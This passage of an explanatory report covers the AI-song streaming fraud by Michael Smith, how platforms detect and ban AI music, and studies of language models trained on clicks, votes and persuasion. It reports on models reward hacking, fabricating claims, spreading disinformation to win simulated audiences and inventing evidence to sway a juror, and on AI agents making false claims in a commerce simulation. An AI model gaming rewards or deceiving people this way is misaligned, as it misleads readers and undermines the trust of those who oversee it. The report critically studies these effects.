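The musician has as many listeners as before but earns 1% less. The table doesn't include the bots' subscription fees, which would add a little to the pool.

### Smith's catalogue and accounts

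The US Department of Justice alleged in its indictment that Smith bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from a co-conspirator. PC Gamer describes the supplier as the head of an AI music company. According to Bitdefender, the files arrived with random letters and numbers for names. Smith gave them titles such as "Zygotes" and "Zyme Bedewing" and credited them to invented artists, including "Calorie Event" and "Calypso Xored".

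Bots played the songs, but people did much of the other work. Popular Science's *Man with AI song catalog ‘defrauds’ streaming services of $10 million* reports that Smith had helpers in the US and abroad who signed up for the accounts by hand. They usually grouped the accounts into discounted family plans and paid with many debit cards. Smith allegedly put about $1.3 million of the proceeds back onto the cards. The indictment also describes a music publicist and a promoter as co-conspirators, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024).

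In 2017 Smith emailed himself a breakdown of the scheme, which the FBI later obtained. CMU (2024), a music business publication, gives the main figures:

- 52 cloud accounts with 20 bots each made 1,040 bots.
- Each bot played about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays.
- At half a cent per play, they would earn $3,307.20 a day, or $1,207,128 a year.

A bot playing 636 songs a day plays one every 2 minutes and 16 seconds around the clock. At Smith's rate per play, it would earn about $95 a month. If its subscription cost $10, the account would take more than nine times as much out of the royalty pool as it paid in. The scheme depended on subscribers paying a flat fee while every play earned money. If services divided each subscriber's fee among only the artists that subscriber played, a bot could not earn more than its subscription cost.

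The email was a projection, and the scheme later grew. By February 2024 Smith was boasting of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019. That works out at 0.3 cents per play and over 2 million plays a day, about three times the daily number in the email. The indictment mentions over a thousand bot accounts running at once, while *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) puts the maximum at 10,000. Prosecutors first alleged that he had obtained more than $10 million, but the plea agreement put the amount at $8,091,843.64.

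### Why he needed so many songs

According to the Justice Department's announcement of the charges, which the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024) reproduces, Smith knew that a billion plays of a single song would make the streaming services suspicious, so he spread the plays over thousands of songs. The Washington Times (2026) reports that prosecutors said he used AI to create the tracks for this reason.

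The plays in Smith's email would total about 241 million a year. If one song by an unknown artist got them all, it would look like a worldwide hit. Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, they come to about three plays per song per day, which is what an obscure musician with a few fans might get.

Smith therefore used AI for a different purpose than the makers of Facebook images and TikTok videos, who generate many variants because one might become popular. He had no use for a popular song, since he decided how often each one was played and a hit would have attracted attention. He needed variety to avoid detection, and the songs only had to be different enough for the services to accept them as separate tracks. He had no reason to monitor which songs did well with listeners, only whether a service or distributor complained.

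Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that a music distributor, a company that delivers songs to streaming services, flagged Michael Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and warned him that October that it would remove his releases. Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy" and went on collecting royalties for years. Spreading the plays did not hide the scheme completely, and he also had to lie when companies questioned him.

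Spotify now pays royalties only on tracks that reach 1,000 streams, which limits how thinly a fraudster can spread plays. If Smith had divided his 241 million annual plays equally among four services and 200,000 songs, each song would have had about 300 plays on Spotify and earned nothing there. For every song to reach the threshold, he could have used at most about 60,000 songs. The threshold makes this kind of fraud easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

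### The sentence

Police arrested Smith in September 2024. According to the Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on March 19, 2026, and Judge John Koeltl sentenced him on October 6. The department calls the technology "super intelligence", but that term usually refers to hypothetical AI far more capable than people, which Smith's song generator was not.

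Prosecutors had asked for close to four years. Cooke describes the case as the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the US, though Danish authorities had already taken such action. Music industry groups told the court that fraudsters saw little legal risk and that a prison sentence was needed to deter them.

Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme hadn't really affected any artists or songwriters, which the prosecution disputed. The loss to each musician was small. Spotify says it alone paid out $10 billion in 2024. If Smith's projected $1.2 million a year had all come from a pool that size, a musician earning $10,000 would have lost about $1.20. The share was larger in earlier years, when services paid out less. But the theft still totaled $8 million, and each musician loses more if many people run such schemes.

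### How much AI music people upload and play

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on AI music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement from October, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. They account for more than half of new tracks on peak days. Some coverage, including *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026), omitted that the share applies only to peak days.

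AI-generated tracks get 1% to 3% of Deezer's streams, and Deezer judged up to 85% of those fraudulent in 2025. If both upper figures hold, bots playing AI songs produce about 2.6% of all streams on Deezer, and people playing them produce less than 0.5%. Deezer says it excludes manipulated streams from royalty payments. If a service did pay for them, a musician earning $10,000 there could lose around $255, far more than Smith alone would have cost them.

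The 85% is a share of plays, not of tracks, so it doesn't establish Deezer's conclusion that the main purpose of uploading AI tracks is evidently fraud. A figure from Tidal, a smaller streaming service, gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) quotes Tidal's music lead, Robert Andersen, as saying that 96% of AI-generated songs get no plays at all. Bots evidently haven't played those songs on Tidal. Some may belong to fraudsters who use bots on other services, but others are probably by hobbyists or people hoping for a hit.

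Real listeners also come across AI music, often without knowing it. Of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In a separate survey for Deezer, 74% of people who use streaming services thought their playlists had no such tracks. The 57% includes anyone with even one AI-generated track, so AI music may still get very little of people's listening time.

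A few AI uploaders attract real listeners, and they compete for the same royalty pool as Smith did with bots. Tubefilter (2026) reports a claim by the group SlopTracker that 49 of these uploaders had taken about $2.5 million from human musicians because people were listening to their tracks.

### How detection works

Services have to detect AI-generated audio and fake plays separately, because someone can use bots to promote a human band's song, and people can enjoy an AI-generated one.

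Deezer detects AI audio by looking for signatures that music generators leave in their output. It trains its detector on examples from generators such as Suno and Udio, and says it can extend the detector to almost any similar tool if it has suitable examples. The company also says it has made progress in recognizing music from generators it has no examples of. It has applied for patents on two detection methods.

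Signs of false plays include a song that suddenly becomes popular and a subscriber who never stops listening. Smith avoided the first sign by spreading the plays across many songs, and his bots used VPNs to hide where they were connecting from. Deezer has said much less about how it decides that a stream is fraudulent, so outsiders can't judge whether its 85% figure is too high or too low.

RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports Deezer's claim that it filters out 99.9% of AI-made music. That figure doesn't measure how many human songs it flags by mistake. If Deezer receives about 90,000 human tracks a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, a hypothetical rate, it would mislabel 900 a day. Even a small error rate matters because mislabeled musicians can lose recommendations or income.

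Deezer's totals are also hard to reconcile. It detected more than 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, and more than 42 million from January 2025 to August 2026. The difference is nearly 118,000 tracks a day for the first eight months of 2026, well above the 90,000 a day that Deezer says it receives. An improved detector may have found AI tracks among older uploads.

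The services produce these figures themselves, and Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies. The low share of listening is more credible than the fraud rate because Digital Music News found that Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify disclose largely similar figures, though those also come from the companies themselves.

### Removing the songs or the payments

Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned AI-generated music in January 2026. Hot Press' *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (2026) quotes the rule, which covers music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI". In July Deezer began deleting fully AI-generated tracks that it had linked to fraudulent plays or that nobody had played for six months.

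Tidal first tried to remove the financial incentive by announcing on June 29 that it would label wholly AI-generated music and pay no royalties on it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. The uploads continued. AI-generated tracks made up 43% of those Tidal received over the 90 days before its next announcement, and more than 60% on November 6. Distributors can send the same track to many services, so an uploader has little reason to leave out one that pays no royalties.

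On November 24 Tidal announced a ban on wholly AI-generated tracks, effective December 9, and prohibited distributors from delivering them. Andersen said the company would delete 29 million songs, while *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) puts the figure at roughly 27 million. Tidal will still accept songs made partly with AI, so a singer who records over an AI-generated backing track could stay on Tidal but might break Bandcamp's rule.

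Spotify has chosen labels and filters over a ban. It removed 75 million spam tracks in 12 months and is introducing an "AI Persona" badge for artists who don't exist. Spotify says the badge concerns the artist's public identity, not how the music was made, so a real person who generates every song with AI would not need one.

Diab (2026) announced on December 4, in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, that YouTube was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts. The tracks can still earn advertising money, according to Flynn (2026) in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music*. The change would have hurt Smith, whose bots used subscriptions, if YouTube had recognized his songs as AI-generated. It does not stop bots from playing human recordings, or AI tracks altered enough to escape detection.

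Musicians who openly release fully AI-generated songs can reasonably object to this rule, because they lose the same income as a fraudster even if they have real listeners and deceive nobody. If the aim were only to stop fraud, YouTube could refuse to pay for false plays, whoever made the music. But Diab justifies the rule by saying that subscribers' money should go to the people who make the music. He told Flynn that musicians who use AI to assist their work can still earn revenue and appear in recommendations.

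That assurance depends on YouTube's ability to tell AI assistance from full generation. If a songwriter writes the words and melody and has AI perform everything, the result could sound just like a song generated from a one-line prompt. Kotzer (2026), in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*, considers automated detectors deeply flawed. He links to the case of a man with the paralysing disease ALS who speaks with an AI voice. YouTube had to restore the man's payments and apologise.

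## Language models trained on clicks and audience approval

Most of the operators described so far use a model as its maker supplied it and change only the instructions. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) includes a typical prompt for marketing text. The prompt gives a model the best-performing version so far and critiques drawn from past results, then asks for five alternatives with the instruction "Try to beat the current best." The model stays the same, and the prompt is its only source of information about this audience.

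Training on the metric puts that information into the model's parameters instead. Developers usually begin with a reward model, a program that predicts how well a text will do with an audience. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes many drafts, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring drafts more likely. The reward model stands in for the audience because training takes far more drafts than a company could show to people.

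### How Meta built AdLlama

AdLlama is a language model that writes variations of Facebook ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained and tested it. All the researchers worked at Meta at the time.

The model runs inside Text Generation, a feature of Meta's tool for advertisers. An advertiser types an ad, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can use, edit or ignore them. Meta can show up to five versions of the same ad and favour the ones that do best. Meta launched the feature in November 2023 with a small version of Llama 2, its own language model, trained only to imitate ads that a larger model had rewritten according to instructions such as "make actionable". Contractors wrote some of the training examples for a second version.

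To train AdLlama, Meta used the results of past tests in which advertisers had written several texts for one ad. All versions of an ad had the same image, title and target audience, so any difference in click-through rate came from the text or from chance. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times, and formed about 7 million pairs from them. In each pair, they marked the text with the higher click-through rate as preferred.

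The reward model gives each text *y* a score *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the prompt. The difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that the first text gets the higher click-through rate:

*P*(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)]))

Two texts with equal scores each have a predicted 50% probability of winning, and a one-point lead raises a text's probability to 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the texts that won.

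On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, probably partly because some of the recorded winners were lucky. An ad with a true click-through rate of 3% gets about 60 clicks from 2,000 showings, but chance commonly moves the count up or down by eight. An ad that is 5% better would average only 63 clicks, so it would often lose. A weak reward model can still be useful if its errors mostly cancel out over millions of comparisons.

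### The reward and its penalties

Jiang and colleagues then trained the text generator to maximize the average value of this expression:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* KL(*π*, *π*₀) − *α* length(*y*)

- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for the ad text *y* that the generator writes in response to *x*.
- *π* is the generator during training, and *π*₀ is a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the generator from before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities for the same text are. It is zero when the two models behave identically.
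- length(*y*) is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the ad.
- *β* and *α* set the size of the two penalties.

The length penalty was needed because the generator tended to write ever longer ads. To use invented numbers, suppose *α* is 0.005, one draft scores 1.0 with 40 tokens, and another scores 1.1 with 90. The penalty lowers the short draft's score to 0.80 and the long one's to 0.65, so training favours the short one.

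The penalty for drifting from the starting model is meant to keep the generator close to text that the reward model can score reliably, which is text that resembles the ads in its training data. A generator that moves far enough away can find odd phrases that get high scores for no good reason. Even with the penalty, the ads became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of training steps, while their scores kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. It is a small example of Goodhart's law, since the generator was getting better at raising its scores and not at writing ads.

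Jiang and colleagues handled the problem by choosing a version of the generator from before the text got worse. They compared versions using a second reward model, trained on different data, and the judgments of a small number of people. People therefore helped choose the model Meta used, although they did not choose the drafts that trained it.

### The ten-week test

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to either AdLlama or the improved imitation model, and the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjusting for differences such as each advertiser's earlier click-through rate, Jiang and colleagues found that the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (*p* = 0.03). This was an increase from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks for every 1,000 times Facebook showed an ad.

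The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the test is fairly good evidence that AdLlama increased clicks but weak evidence about how much. Without the adjustments, the rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%.

Better wording may not explain the whole increase in click-through rate. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, about 20 each instead of 17, but not more ads. Meta's delivery system therefore had more versions of each ad to choose from, which could raise the click-through rate even if the average version was no better. The test also included every eligible ad an advertiser made, even those with no AI text, and the comparison group also had an AI model, so the test didn't measure how AdLlama's ads compare with ads people write without AI.

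Jiang and colleagues did not report whether the ads were true. The reward does not favor an accurate claim over a false one that gets the same number of clicks. The penalty for drifting may discourage wild inventions, and advertisers had to approve each text before it ran, but they may be willing to approve exaggerations.

Jiang and colleagues did not report sales either. They acknowledge that advertisers ultimately want purchases, but say they used clicks because purchases are rarer and the data are noisier. They still describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which follows only if the extra visitors are about as likely to buy as the others. If a more exciting ad attracts people who leave when they see the product, the advertiser gains little and the visitors have wasted their time.

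AdLlama learned from one batch of past results and did not update during the test. Jiang and colleagues suggest training it on the performance of its own ads, which would complete the feedback loop. Repeated rounds of training would give the model more opportunities to exploit whatever clicks fail to measure.

### Chai's chatbots

An earlier system used audience behaviour to keep people talking to chatbots. Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on conversations from the app. A reply counted as good if the user kept talking afterwards, did not press the button for a different reply, or both.

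The chatbot generated four possible replies to each message, and the reward model selected which one to send. This changed what users saw but not the chatbot's parameters, so it was a step towards training on engagement rather than an example of it. Irvine and colleagues describe it the same way.

They gave each version to a separate group of new users and compared the groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model:

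| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error for the last column is about 4.5 percentage points. All the figures are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13.

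Rewarding long conversations produced the longest conversations but brought back the fewest people, so conversation length was a poor proxy for retention. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who return enjoy the conversations. Some surely do, but people who feel unable to stop would also return, and the study did not measure loneliness, dependence or mood. The paper also seems unfinished, since it reports one improvement as "X%" and contains a reminder to add an explanation.

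### A headline writer for 100 million people

By 2026, companies were using clicks to train models that write for very large audiences. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu describe a system that rewrites headlines in an unnamed feed with about 100 million daily users.

The reward model learned from 8 million pairs of headlines with clearly different click-through rates. Chen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an open model, to write several headlines for each item at once. The reward combined the predicted click-through rate with four other things:

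- whether a second program judged the headline safe and consistent with the article
- whether it had a suitable length
- how much it differed from the editor's original
- how much the headlines in the set differed from each other

A separate program decides which headline each user sees. At first it shows each new headline to some users, gradually favours those that get more clicks, and drops any that are very likely to be worse than the editor's. Once it has enough data, it switches to predicting each user's clicks from details such as age, education, estimated spending and recent interests. Two people can therefore see different headlines for the same article without an editor choosing either one.

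In a live test, the system raised click-through rates by 2.57% and dwell time, the time users spent, by 0.87% compared with the original headlines. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error. They conclude that because dwell time rose, the headlines are not clickbait and the system serves "genuine user utility". This goes too far, because dwell time is another engagement metric. It also rose less than clicks did, so if the figure covers all the time people spent reading, the average click led to slightly less reading than before.

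They got their most informative result by removing parts of the reward in an offline experiment. The consistency score below comes from software that checks whether the article supports the headline, and higher is better.

| How the model learned | Predicted appeal | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating popular headlines | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.17 |
| Reward without the factual check | 12.79 | 47.32 |

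Without the factual check, the model wrote headlines that should attract more clicks but that the articles often did not support. When the check was included, its headlines were both more consistent with the articles and more appealing than the imitation model's. Training on clicks therefore does not have to make headlines less accurate, but it did here when the check was left out.

It is unclear whether real readers would have clicked more on the unfaithful headlines, which Chen and colleagues, with good reason, did not test on the public. They describe the headlines as exploiting the click model's biases. If so, some of the predicted increase in clicks would not have happened.

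### Google's rewritten headlines

Google has also replaced publishers' headlines with AI-generated ones in Discover, its personalised feed. MobileSyrup's *Google Discover experiment replaces news headlines with misleading AI-generated ones* (2025) covered the test in December. Ars Technica had warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a games console, but Google's headline was "Steam Machine price revealed", according to The Decoder. Google tells publishers not to use clickbait in Discover.

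In January 2026 Google made the AI-written headlines a permanent feature. CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) describes a PCMag article that appeared under "US reverses foreign drone ban", although the article reported the opposite. Google says the text is a title for a trending topic, but it looks like a headline and often leads to only one article. 9to5Google found that readers have to tap "See more" to learn that AI wrote it.

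Google justified keeping the feature by saying it "performs well for user satisfaction", but the reporting contains no details of how the company measured satisfaction. Readers who don't realize a headline is false may still be satisfied with it.

None of these reports establishes that Google trained the headline model on clicks. A general-purpose model can drop an important "not" when shortening a headline, even if it was never trained on engagement. The errors belong with the evidence on AI summaries until Google discloses more about the system. They show that a platform can attribute claims to publishers that they never made, at a scale no content farm could match. In March, Google also tested rewritten headlines in ordinary search results, but told CJR that it had no plans to introduce them widely.

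### Moloch's Bargain

Meta's test measured real clicks but not falsehoods. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou of Stanford University trained language models to win over simulated audiences and checked whether the models became less honest. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

El and Zou used two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three settings:

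- In sales, the model read an Amazon product description and wrote a sales pitch.
- In elections, it read the biography of a candidate for the US Congress and wrote a campaign statement.
- On social media, it read a news article and wrote a post to get as many likes as possible.

Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The instructions always told the model to stay faithful to the source.

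GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience. For each of 20 characters, it read two competing messages, wrote down what the character thought of them and chose one. The characters came from a dataset of fictional profiles, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and loves her dog, and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

The researchers compared two ways of learning from this audience. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two drafts, the audience votes, and the model trains only on the winner, as if it were a correct answer. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what all 20 characters thought of the drafts. The idea is that a comment such as "I like that it mentions the battery" contains more information than a vote. Neither method needs a separate reward model.

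El and Zou then had a larger model, GPT-4o, check the messages for five kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives the share of messages that it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

| Setting and check | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
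| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

The flagged share rose in nine of the ten comparisons. In the tenth, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by 29%, even though the simulated users liked the posts better after training.

### What the 188.6% means

In the best-known result, a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation after Qwen was trained with text feedback. Both figures are easy to misread.

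When simulated users chose between a post from the trained model and one from the original, they picked the trained model's 57.5% of the time. The 7.5% figure is the margin over an even split, in percentage points, not an increase in likes.

The 188.6% figure is the relative increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. In a test set of 1,024 articles, that means about 49 flagged posts instead of 17. The increase is too large to be due to chance in the selection of test articles, but more than 95% of the trained model's posts still passed the check. Llama's posts contained more disinformation than Qwen's even after Llama's rate had fallen, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the training.

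The check for disinformation is also narrow, because GPT-4o only had to answer whether a post introduced numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source. In one example, an article about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, reported at least 78 deaths, and the trained model wrote that the attack had killed 80. That is an important error in news about a massacre. But the check would miss a post that blamed the wrong group for the bombing if it added no numbers. It would also count a correct figure from another source as disinformation.

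El and Zou's abstract pairs gains in sales and elections with increases in harmful behavior from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more misrepresentation. The gain comes from Llama trained by rejection fine-tuning, for which misrepresentation rose only 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs a 4.9% gain from Llama with increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism from Qwen. The Llama run that produced the 4.9% gain had 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist language. The harmful behavior measured still increased in all of these runs.

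Qwen's sales results fit poorly with the idea of a bargain in which a model becomes less honest but sells more. Rejection fine-tuning raised its misrepresentation by 57%, from about 9 pitches to 15, while its success with customers barely changed. With numbers that small, the increase in misrepresentation may be chance.

### Simulated readers and automated judges

The amount of harmful content the models produced depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. They repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. On average, populist language rose again by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, while disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. On social media, Qwen's disinformation rose by 77% with text feedback but fell by 12% with rejection fine-tuning.

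Unlike either audience, real readers can look up a claim, remember that a seller lied to them or stop following an account. El and Zou point out that such reactions might discourage fabrication. But real readers also often skim, which could make the problem worse. GPT-4o-mini may be biased toward text in its own style, so a model could win its votes by learning that style.

El and Zou tested the product descriptions on people, but did not run a similar test for elections or social media. They recruited 40 participants online, removed two who failed attention checks and asked the rest to choose between pairs of descriptions. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% with the simulated customers. El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about two dozen, so the result is less certain than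 their *p*-value of 0.00016 suggests. The participants spent no money and could not see whether a description was true.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) gives other researchers reason to be cautious about asking a model what readers want. It predicts which of two headlines for the same story won in real tests by the website Upworthy. It also compares a simulated reader's answers with what real readers did, and warns against trusting the simulated answers. Its predictions are about clicks and don't address whether reading the story did anyone any good.

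The automated judge, GPT-4o, is a smaller problem. El and Zou compared its answers with human labels on 20 messages per check. It agreed with the human labels on 18 of the 20 for social media disinformation, but missed four of ten examples of unsafe encouragement. Samples this small can show that a judge is useless, but not how accurately it measures a change from 1.6% to 1.9%. El and Zou also ran the judge three times on each set of messages, which shows how consistent the judge is but not whether training the same model again would produce the same behaviour.

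### Rewarding votes and persuasion

No study from 2026 among those that build on *Moloch's Bargain* repeats its experiment exactly, but several test the same idea in other ways.

*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used real approval instead of a simulated audience. The study trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. A comment counted as successful if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. The study then used the reward model to train six small language models, once on Reddit conversations and once on ordinary chatbot conversations.

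Factual accuracy fell in both versions, even when the models had seen no Reddit text and learned only from the reward model's scores. Scott and Roberts therefore conclude that the problem lies in what Reddit users reward. However, models trained on ordinary conversations generally became less toxic and relied less on stereotypes, and most got better at recognizing humour and sentiment. Training on Reddit conversations made some models more toxic and others less so.

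Scott and Roberts built a second reward model that was given details about the post as well as the conversation. It predicted Reddit votes more accurately, but the language models trained with it were worse, probably because it had learned things about Reddit that didn't help in writing a good reply.

The clearest evidence that rewarding a model for success can make it produce falsehoods comes from a simulated courtroom. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used 1,221 criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and had three rounds to persuade another model, playing the juror, to convict. The prosecutor was rewarded for how far it moved the juror's belief in a conviction, plus a little for using the right format. The experiment rewarded persuasion rather than engagement,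 but an advertiser or a campaign could want much the same thing.

Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could define a fabrication exactly, as a claim that nothing on the list supports. This is a better test than looking for added numbers. Before training, the smallest prosecutor model moved a juror from 10% convinced to about 59%. After training, it moved the juror to about 96%, and its fabricated claims rose from roughly one per trial to more than six. It also fabricated claims in conversations about houses and nutrition, which it had not been trained on.

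Logical argument was also associated with large changes in the juror's belief. The reward did not distinguish between a good argument and an invented witness, so training could reinforce either. Some fabrications may not have been deliberate lies. When the researchers asked the prosecutor models whether their own invented claims were true, later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognizing the inventions.

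Of the fixes Wei and colleagues then tried, the best compromise combined instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonesty. Training the models only to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest. Like Chen and colleagues' factual check for headlines, the penalty works only on violations that the checking program detects. In the courtroom, one model served as both juror and judge of honesty, so the same trick might have worked on it in both roles.

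Models can make false claims in a competition even without this kind of training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing businesses in a simulation. A classifier flagged 12.6% of the emails, mostly for false factual claims, although the simulation wasn't designed to provoke dishonesty. Agents misbehaved more when they were short of stock. Studies of engagement training therefore have to compare each model with the same model before training, as El and Zou did, rather than with a standard of perfect honesty.

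### The missing experiment

The studies with real audiences measured clicks, return visits and dwell time, and were written by researchers at companies that profit from all three. The most careful checks for falsehoods were in studies that used small models and simulated readers. Chen and colleagues came closest to doing both, but they checked the unfaithful headlines only offline. Nobody has shown whether a deployed model trained on engagement deceives more people than the model it replaced.

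Meta could use its AdLlama test to find out whether the choice of model affected how honest the ads were. It assigned advertisers to the two models at random, so a difference in honesty between the two groups of ads would be strong evidence that the model caused it. Reviewers who did not know which model an advertiser had used could compare a sample of ads with the products they describe. If false claims rose from 1% to 1.5% of ads, about the size of Qwen's increase in sales pitches, detecting the rise would take very roughly 8,000 ads from each group, and more if many came from the same advertisers. The test produced about 640,000 ad variations. Refunds and complaints would show whether the extra clicks had harmed buyers.

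## Effects on trust, human creators and training data

AI-generated content can also affect people who never click on it. An illustrator may lose buyers to it, and a museum's visitors may stop trusting its photographs. The size of these effects depends partly on how much AI content exists, which few companies disclose.

### How many AI videos people generate

*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos a year with specialized text-to-video services. The researchers measured two of these services. OpenAI's Sora had a feed that listed every public video with its length, resolution and prompt. The researchers' program recorded 3.3 million videos from the feed over 54 days between February and April 2026, shortly before OpenAI closed Sora. HeyGen showed a running total on its home page, which the researchers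 checked about every five minutes for three months.

For six other services, they converted the companies' own statements into yearly rates:

| Service | Videos a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | 22 million | Crawl of the public feed |
| HeyGen | 111 million | Counter on the home page, including private videos |
| Vidu | 267 million | Company |
| Kling | 360 million | Company |
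| MiniMax | 430 million | Company |
| Higgsfield | 560 million | Company |
| Google's Veo, in its Flow tool | 660 million | Company |
| Grok Imagine | 3.8 billion | Company |

Coignion and colleagues measured only about 2% of the yearly total of 6.2 billion themselves, while about 61% comes from xAI's Grok Imagine. xAI reported 1.245 billion clips in 30 days, which the researchers divided by four because Grok Imagine makes about four versions for each prompt. Counting every version would raise the yearly total to more than 17 billion.

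The total of 6.2 billion is probably too low, because it leaves out services such as ByteDance's Seedance, for which no figures exist. However, Higgsfield resells other companies' models, so the total may include some videos twice.

None of these figures measure how many videos people watch. Users discard drafts, keep clips private or join several into one longer video. The average clip in the study lasts about 6.5 seconds, so a one-minute video takes about nine. The number of AI videos generated is close to the number of videos uploaded to YouTube, which is about 20 million a day. But the average YouTube upload lasts more than ten minutes, so the total length of the AI videos is about 1% of the total length of YouTube uploads. A single AI video can still draw a large audience. Li and Banks describe a one-minute video about a ginger cat who loses his partner to a rich white cat, which has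 186.5 million views.

The study is mainly about environmental harm, which affects everyone, whether or not they watch the videos. Its median estimate for 2026 is 724 gigawatt-hours of electricity and about 124,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases, though emissions could plausibly range from 24,000 to 409,000 tonnes. The estimate covers all uses of these services, including advertising and private experiments, so the share that comes from slop is unknown.

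### Belief in genuine material

The Auschwitz Memorial has complained that people now dismiss its real photographs as AI-generated. This reflects a common fear that fakes will make people stop believing genuine material. Experiments support the narrower claim that people become more suspicious of news when warned about AI.

In *Echoes of Doubt*, an online experiment with 897 Canadian adults, some participants watched videos explaining how ChatGPT and Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made participants more likely to call news false, but no better at telling false news from true.

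More suspicion does not necessarily hurt trustworthy publishers. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show some of its readers how hard it is to distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. Trust in news, including the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations, a small drop that would move an average reader to about the 46th percentile. Yet daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% soon afterwards, and after five months about a third fewer subscribers had cancelled.

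Campante and colleagues explain that a reliable source becomes more valuable when fakes are common, even if readers trust it slightly less than before. This could be true of a respected newspaper with paying subscribers but not of a small local site that strangers come across in a feed. One of the researchers also works for the newspaper in the study.

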